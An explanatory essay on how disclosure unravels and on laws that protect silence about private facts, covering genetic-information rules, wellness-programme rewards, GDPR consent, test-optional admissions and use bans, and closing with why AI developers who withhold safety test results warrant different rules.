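A ban on asking blocks only one step between a private fact and its consequences. A law can also forbid the sender to volunteer the fact, or forbid the receiver to verify it, draw conclusions from silence, or act on the information. Peppet compares "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use" rules and concludes that "don't use" rules are most likely to stop unraveling.

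| Step the rule blocks | Example | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting | American employers may not ask staff about disabilities | Job-related questions and volunteered answers |
| Volunteering | American banks may not publish their examination reports | Other signs of a bank's health |
| Verifying | Voters cannot prove how they voted in a secret ballot | Unproven claims |
| Inferring from silence | American juries may not hold a defendant's silence against them | Civil cases |
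| Acting on the information | American health insurers may not use genetic test results | Life insurance |

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) leaves the same gap as salary history bans, because applicants in excellent health can still mention it.

The rule for banks closes that gap. Peppet explains that without it, banks with good reports would publish them, depositors would move their money to those banks, and weaker banks that might have survived would fail. Regulators do publish stress tests of the largest banks. The first results, in 2009, set off no runs, but the government had promised capital to any bank that fell short. A similar rule for individuals would be hard to defend, since forbidding people to describe themselves on a résumé would violate their freedom of speech. People also find other signals to use instead. Some colleges promise to ignore applicants' financial need,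 but they can still favour those who apply early and commit to attending, which applicants who need to compare offers of financial aid are less likely to do.

A secret ballot lets people say how they voted but not prove it. Before 1958, Chilean parties supplied their own ballot papers, so landlords could tell how their workers voted. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) found that right-wing parties did much better where many workers depended on landlords, and that this difference disappeared after the state introduced an official ballot. Postal votes and photographs of marked ballots weaken the protection of a secret ballot.

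Jurors deliberate in private, so it is harder to tell whether they obey the instruction to ignore a defendant's silence. College admissions provide better evidence on such promises.

### Genetic information

Unraveling could start in health insurance if people with good genetic test results showed them to insurers to get lower premiums, which would put pressure on others to disclose theirs. Congress debated this problem for over a decade before passing the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008. Under GINA, health insurers may not use genetic information to set premiums or decide whom to cover, so people can't get a discount by disclosing good results.

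The act also bars employers from requesting, requiring or purchasing genetic information, with six exceptions, according to IR Global's *EEOC Proposes Rules Under GINA for Wellness Programs*. Genetic information includes relatives' illnesses as well as DNA tests. In 2015 a jury awarded about $2.2 million to two Georgia warehouse workers whose employer had tested their DNA to find out who was leaving faeces in the building. The ban on requests applied even though the employer had no interest in the workers' health.

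GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, so people who fear a bad result may still avoid genetic tests. The law's effect on health insurance is hard to measure because Congress passed it before genetic tests were common. Peppet also reports doubts that regulators can completely prevent insurers from using the information.

### How large a reward can be before refusing is no longer a choice

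Both GINA and the ADA let employers collect medical information through a "voluntary" health programme. Staff might fill in a questionnaire or have their blood pressure measured in return for cheaper insurance.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment rules in both laws, used to forbid rewards for disclosing protected information. In 2016 it began allowing rewards or penalties of up to 30% of the cost of insuring one employee. The law firm Constangy points out that an employer could add another 30% for information about a spouse's health. AARP, which represents older Americans, sued the EEOC.

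In *AARP v. EEOC*, Judge Bates (2017) found that "voluntary" could mean either free from coercion or "without valuable consideration", which would rule out any payment. He accepted the EEOC's choice of the first meaning, but found nothing in the agency's records to explain why a 30% reward left people free to refuse.

The EEOC said it had matched the limit in federal health insurance rules. Those rules were meant to prevent discrimination by insurers and did not address whether participation was voluntary. They also capped rewards only in programmes that required people to meet a health target, which made up about 5% of programmes at large firms. The agency also cited "current insurance rates" but conceded that it had not analysed how those rates affected people's choices.

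An analysis could have started with income, because the same reward is a larger share of a low-wage worker's salary. A survey in the EEOC's records defined low-wage workers as those earning under $23,000 and high-wage workers as those earning over $57,000. If insurance for one person costs $6,000, the maximum reward is $1,800, which is 8% of a $23,000 salary but 3% of a $57,000 one. Adding a spouse doubles both percentages. A manager might give up that money to keep a diagnosis private when a cleaner could not afford to.

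Bates at first left the rules in force and told the EEOC to reconsider them, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The agency did not replace them, so the court struck them down from January 2019, as SHRM's *EEOC Proposes—Then Suspends—Regulations on Wellness Program Incentives* describes. In 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only minimal rewards in many programmes, then suspended the proposal. No new limit appears to have followed, so employers do not know how large a reward the law allows.

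### Free consent in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to data use to be "freely given". Consent is not free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". Regulators also consider whether a company makes a service conditional on data it does not need to provide that service. A company can require a user's location to give directions in a navigation app, but it would struggle to justify requiring the same user to accept advertising based on that location.

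European regulators advised in 2020 that employees can rarely consent freely, because they depend on their employer. But they said employees can validly consent to a film crew recording part of their office, for example, if those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. Meta's American staff had no such alternative when the company first told them it would record their computers.

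However, the GDPR permits data use without consent in some cases, such as when an employer has a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's. The employee can object, but an objection does not automatically stop the data use. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000, partly for leading employees to think it was relying on their consent when it had other legal grounds. Under the law, the firm could not present the data use as a choice, but employees still had no general right to refuse it.

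Consumers have more protection, although refusing may still cost them money. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Facebook users must be able to refuse uses of their data that the service does not need and still keep the service, if necessary for "an appropriate fee". Meta then offered a version without advertising, at first for €9.99 a month on the web. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million, under a separate law on large digital platforms, for making users choose between paying and accepting the data use.

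### California's rule against retaliation

The California Consumer Privacy Act forbids businesses from retaliating against people who use their rights under the act, such as the right to have their data deleted or to stop its sale. A business may not respond by refusing service, raising prices or lowering quality. Since 2023 the rule has also protected employees, job applicants and contractors.

But businesses may charge different prices if the difference is reasonably related to what the person's data is worth to the business. They may also pay people for their data if people opt in and can leave at any time, and if the terms are not "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious". The state's regulations give the example of a music service that lets people opt out of data sales only if they pay $5 a month, which is unlawful unless the fee is reasonably related to the value of the data. A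 $5 fee would be hard to defend if the data earned the company 50 cents a month.

The exception is based on what a refusal costs the business, although the pressure on a customer also depends on income. It may also allow some adverse inference. Data that identifies expensive customers is valuable because it helps a business avoid undercharging them, so a business could use that value to justify the same price gap that unraveling would produce. In 2022 California's attorney general warned several large companies about loyalty programmes that did not properly explain their terms. The warnings show some enforcement, but they don't show whether refusing now costs customers less.

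The act also gives people no general right to refuse collection, so Meta's employees in California probably could not have used it to opt out of the recording.

### Recent rules for AI

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' or students' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Employees cannot waive the ban, so those who are usually cheerful cannot put pressure on the others by agreeing to be monitored. The act also bans some forms of social scoring in which people are treated worse because of their behaviour in an unrelated setting.

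From January 2027, California regulations completed in 2025 will let people opt out of some automated decisions about work, housing and loans. Businesses must tell them that retaliation is illegal. The exceptions are broad. A business can offer an appeal to a human instead, and many hiring systems are exempt if they work as intended and do not discriminate. Even where the right applies, people who opt out have to trust the human reviewer not to speculate about their reasons.

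### Admission tests

American colleges have tried two policies meant to protect applicants who don't submit scores from the SAT or ACT, the standard admission tests. Test-optional colleges let applicants decide whether to submit scores and promise not to penalize those who don't. Test-blind colleges ignore scores even if applicants send them.

*Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, by McManus, Howell and Hurwitz, found that applicants to 50 colleges withheld low scores and disclosed high ones. A missing score therefore suggested a low one, yet many applicants still withheld theirs. *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, by Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, cites a figure of 43% for users of a shared application form in 2022–23. Many of these applicants may have believed promises like the University of Southern California's that they would "not be penalized or put at a disadvantage".

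*Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2024) considers what such a promise could mean. The table applies its reasoning to applicants with similar grades whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| What the college assumes about a missing score | Who submits |
|---|---|
| It equals the average of all similar applicants, 50 | Those above 50 |
| It equals the average of the submitted scores | Nobody |
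| It equals the average of the withheld scores | Almost everyone |

The second row shows unraveling in reverse. If everyone above 50 submits, a missing score counts as the average submitted score, 75, so applicants between 50 and 75 stop submitting. That raises the average to 87.5, and the process continues until no one submits.

Even a promise to count a missing score as 50 may do applicants little good. Suppose a college wants students with scores above 40. Everyone who scored 50 or less withholds their score, and this group averages 25, so the college does best to reject all of them. It can keep its promise by also rejecting anyone who submits a score of 50 or less. Applicants between 40 and 50 would have got in if scores had been compulsory. Low scorers do benefit if their grades are so good that applicants with the same grades who withhold their scores still average above the college's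 bar.

A college has no obvious reason to want less information. In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein and colleagues prove that a college able to commit to its rules can do at least as well by requiring scores as by making them optional. It could ask applicants whether they would have withheld their scores if allowed, then ignore the scores of those who say yes. The proof assumes, among other things, that taking the test costs applicants nothing and that the college does not care how its decisions look to others.

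Their longer paper drops the assumption about appearances. Suppose outsiders want a college to admit only applicants who score above 40, and measure their objection to each wrong decision by how many points the applicant's score is from 40. If the college admits everyone and the scores are visible, outsiders object to the 40% of applicants who score below 40, by an average of 20 points each, or 8 points per applicant overall. If the scores are hidden, outsiders assume each applicant has the average score of 50 and object to no one. The college makes the same decisions with less criticism, so a receiver can support a right to silence for its own benefit.

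Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, studied Dartmouth College, where 46% of applicants withheld their test scores. Some had sent scores but asked the college not to use them, so the researchers could compare similar applicants who did and did not disclose. Among disadvantaged applicants scoring at least 1420 out of 1600, those who disclosed had a 10.2% chance of admission, compared with 2.9% for those who didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Many who withheld their scores seem not to have known that Dartmouth judges scores against an applicant's background and gives more weight to a 1400 from a struggling school. Dartmouth has since reinstated its test requirement.

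Chen and Jin (2025), in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, tested voluntary score reporting in a laboratory. Jin also co-wrote the guessing game study. Each subject had a public mark, representing grades and background, and a private score, both from 1 to 5. A computer admitted the half with the highest predicted totals. Under the stricter of two rules for missing scores, 90% of subjects with a private score of 3 and the lowest public mark reported their score, but only 21% of those with the same score and the highest public mark did. Subjects with strong public marks could rely on them and withhold a mediocre score.

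Chen and Jin then simulated other policies, measuring diversity by the spread of public marks. The test-blind college did worst on both academic preparation and diversity because it could choose only by those marks. A college with different aims might do better. *Test-Optional College Admissions* found that elite American colleges enrolled more first-generation and lower-income students with high grades and lower scores after making tests optional.

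The University of California has ignored test scores in admissions since 2020, with mixed results. *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that more students now return for a second year and that graduation rates and first-year grades have risen, although a university task force had feared that retention and grades would fall. But about 3,000 current and former professors want the tests back because they see more students with weak maths and writing. The university says in *Undergraduate admissions policies* that the data do not show that its policy caused the weaker maths results, partly because it has no comparable course data from before the pandemic. Its governing board expects a recommendation by June 2027.

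### What protected silence costs

Suppose a law makes receivers pay silent senders 50, the average quality in the 0-to-100 example. Senders above 50 disclose, and those below 50 stay silent. The silent senders are worth 25 on average, so receivers lose an average of 25 on each of them, or an average of 12.5 across all senders.

A flat levy of 12.5 on every sender covers the loss. Silent senders then keep 37.5, and senders who disclose keep their quality minus 12.5.

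Receivers cannot recover the money from disclosers alone. If they deduct 10 from what they pay each discloser, everyone below 60 stays silent. Averaged over all senders, receivers then collect 4 from disclosers and lose 12 on the silent group. If they deduct 30, they collect 6 and lose 8. They break even only when nobody discloses, so a rule meant to protect the choice about whether to disclose ends up removing it.

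A use ban avoids this loss by paying everyone 50. Senders at 90 now give up 40, and senders at 10 gain 40.

| Sender's quality | After full unraveling | Silence paid 50, with levy | Use ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 47.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 77.5 | 50 |

Funding protected silence through the levy hurts even some of the senders who stay silent, such as one with a quality of 40. Every sender with a quality below 62.5 does better under the use ban than under the levy. But the levy preserves more information, because receivers still learn the exact quality of each sender in the upper half.

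A use ban works only if the best senders stay. Suppose senders can earn 60% of their quality elsewhere, perhaps by working for themselves. If the payment is 50, those with quality above 83 leave. The average quality of the rest is about 42, so the payment falls to that level and everyone above 69 leaves. This continues until hardly anyone remains. If senders could earn only 40% of their quality elsewhere, even the best would stay. Governments can stop people from leaving an insurance market by making insurance compulsory, but they can hardly compel people to take a particular job.

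### Why the rule must bind every competitor

Suppose a use ban binds only one of two employers. The regulated employer pays everyone 50, while its rival pays each person an amount equal to the quality they prove. Everyone above 50 moves to the rival, and the regulated employer has to cut pay to 25. The original chain of disclosure then follows, except that people disclose by changing employers.

Protected silence with a levy fails in the same way. At first, everyone above 37.5 leaves because they do better at the rival. The remaining workers average 18.75, so the levy has to rise until they keep only that amount, and then those above 18.75 leave too.

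Dessein and colleagues find a weaker version among colleges. Suppose a test-optional college admits silent applicants, those who don't submit scores, and their scores run from 0 to 50. An equally popular rival requires scores and accepts anyone above 30. Half of the silent applicants above 30 choose the rival, but everyone below 30 comes to the test-optional college. The average score of those who enrol there falls from 25 to about 21. The college might respond by requiring scores too. But a college that already wanted to reject silent applicants can benefit, because outsiders object less to rejecting a weaker group.

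Competition protected silence in the car insurance study, but it has the opposite effect when rivals can reward those who disclose.

### Changing the information itself

A government or platform can limit what there is to disclose instead of policing receivers, for example with a pass-or-fail certificate. If the only available proof is that someone scores above 40, those who pass receive 70 and the others 20. Employers learn that someone passed but not their score. A lower bar protects more people but leaves a lower-scoring group below it. At a bar of 10, only a tenth fail, and they receive 5.

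The top scorers can undermine the certificate by showing their exact scores. Once those above 70 do so, the others who passed average 55, so those above 55 have a reason to show their scores too, and the process repeats. To prevent this, the tester must withhold exact scores from everyone, including the people who took the test.

Another design reports only a group's average, so a company could measure a team's output without learning what each member did. But a change in the average can reveal a newcomer's figure. If nine people average 50 and the average falls to 46 when a tenth joins, the newcomer scored 10. Large groups and infrequent reports make it harder to work out one person's figure, but they also give each member less reason to work hard, because the others share the benefit.

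American credit bureaus must remove most bankruptcies from credit reports after ten years, except when the report is for a large loan or some well-paid jobs. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, found that people's credit scores and card limits rose substantially after the removal. These borrowers later defaulted more often than their scores before the removal had predicted, so lenders bore some of the cost.

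Deleting records does not protect the choice not to disclose if people with good records save a copy, because having no copy then looks bad. Peppet describes a proposal for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they could not open during their lifetimes. Nobody could then hold it against a president that the diary stayed closed.

When records can go missing at random, a sender may be silent for innocent reasons. If a system erased a quarter of all records at random and never revealed which, a silent sender would receive 33.3, as in Dye's model. But a sender of quality 90 whose record was erased would lose nearly 57. If senders could try four times to get a complete record, only one in 256 would fail every time by chance, and a silent sender would receive only about 6. The system would therefore have to limit retries and keep its list of erased records secret.

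### The case against protecting silence

The losses described so far are transfers between people, but hidden information can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose training a worker costs 30 and produces a benefit equal to the worker's quality. An employer that knows everyone's quality trains only those above 30, for an average gain of 24.5 per worker. An employer that cannot use this information trains everyone and gains an average of 20. The difference of 4.5 is lost rather than transferred, and no levy can recover it. Something similar happens at colleges. Higher Ed Dive reports that students who withheld scores had lower first-year grades, so colleges knew less about who needed help.

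Protecting the choice not to disclose can also weaken people's incentive to behave well. Peppet quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that privacy makes it a little easier to default on loans, embezzle and shirk. Car insurance provides some evidence for this, because drivers took more care while their insurer monitored them. The argument is much weaker for genetic information, because people can't improve their genes by trying harder.

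A use ban also transfers money from people with good records to people with bad ones, so a careful driver on a low income may subsidize a reckless rich one. Peppet expects educated and affluent people to lead the opposition to such rules, because they often have the best records to show. If the aim is to help the poor, direct payments may be better targeted.

Receivers who cannot see individual facts may also guess a person's quality from group membership. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 80 in one group and from 20 to 100 in another. An employer that may not use individual records but knows each worker's group pays members of the first group 40 and members of the second 60. A member of the first group with a quality of 70 gets 40 instead of 70.

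Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, found that the gap in callbacks between white and black applicants widened after New Jersey and New York City stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications. At employers that removed the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

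Laws can forbid such guesses too. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers that use AI from using ZIP codes as a substitute for race or other protected traits. But a decision-maker may then discard useful evidence. In one of Dessein and colleagues' examples, a college barred from considering race stops looking at test scores because it wants to admit more people from a group with lower average scores.

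The objection about group guesses is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. In the simulated salary history ban, hiding past salaries narrowed the gap between men's and women's offers, but hiding an accurate individual record is more likely to hurt people whom employers already underestimate.

### Why workers and developers need different rules

When a worker withholds a health record, the employer or other workers usually bear the cost. A society can reasonably decide to share that cost so that people don't have to reveal their illnesses to keep a job. The worker may also have few other employers to choose from, and nobody can undo the disclosure once the employer knows the diagnosis.

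An AI developer that withholds evidence of danger shifts the risk to people who may have no dealings with it. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI tested models that could break into Hugging Face's systems, and it couldn't charge more for the risk or take its business elsewhere. A rule that made customers ignore a developer's missing test results would also weaken the reward for safety work. Suppose a developer can spend 10 to raise its model's quality from 30 to 60. If buyers see the result and pay for the improvement, the developer gains 20 after the cost. If every developer is paid 50 whatever its model's quality, it loses the 10 it spent.

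Developers also seldom have as personal a reason for secrecy as a worker has for keeping a medical record private. Their commercial secrets can justify limits on publication, but a regulator or independent tester can examine much of that information in confidence, as with some incident reports.

The law should depend on who is at risk as well as on whether a person or a company is disclosing. A pilot's epilepsy endangers passengers, which is why the ADA lets employers ask medical questions that a job makes necessary. Monitoring drivers is a harder case because it intrudes on their privacy but may prevent injuries to others. Developers sometimes protect the public by withholding information, such as details of unfixed security flaws.
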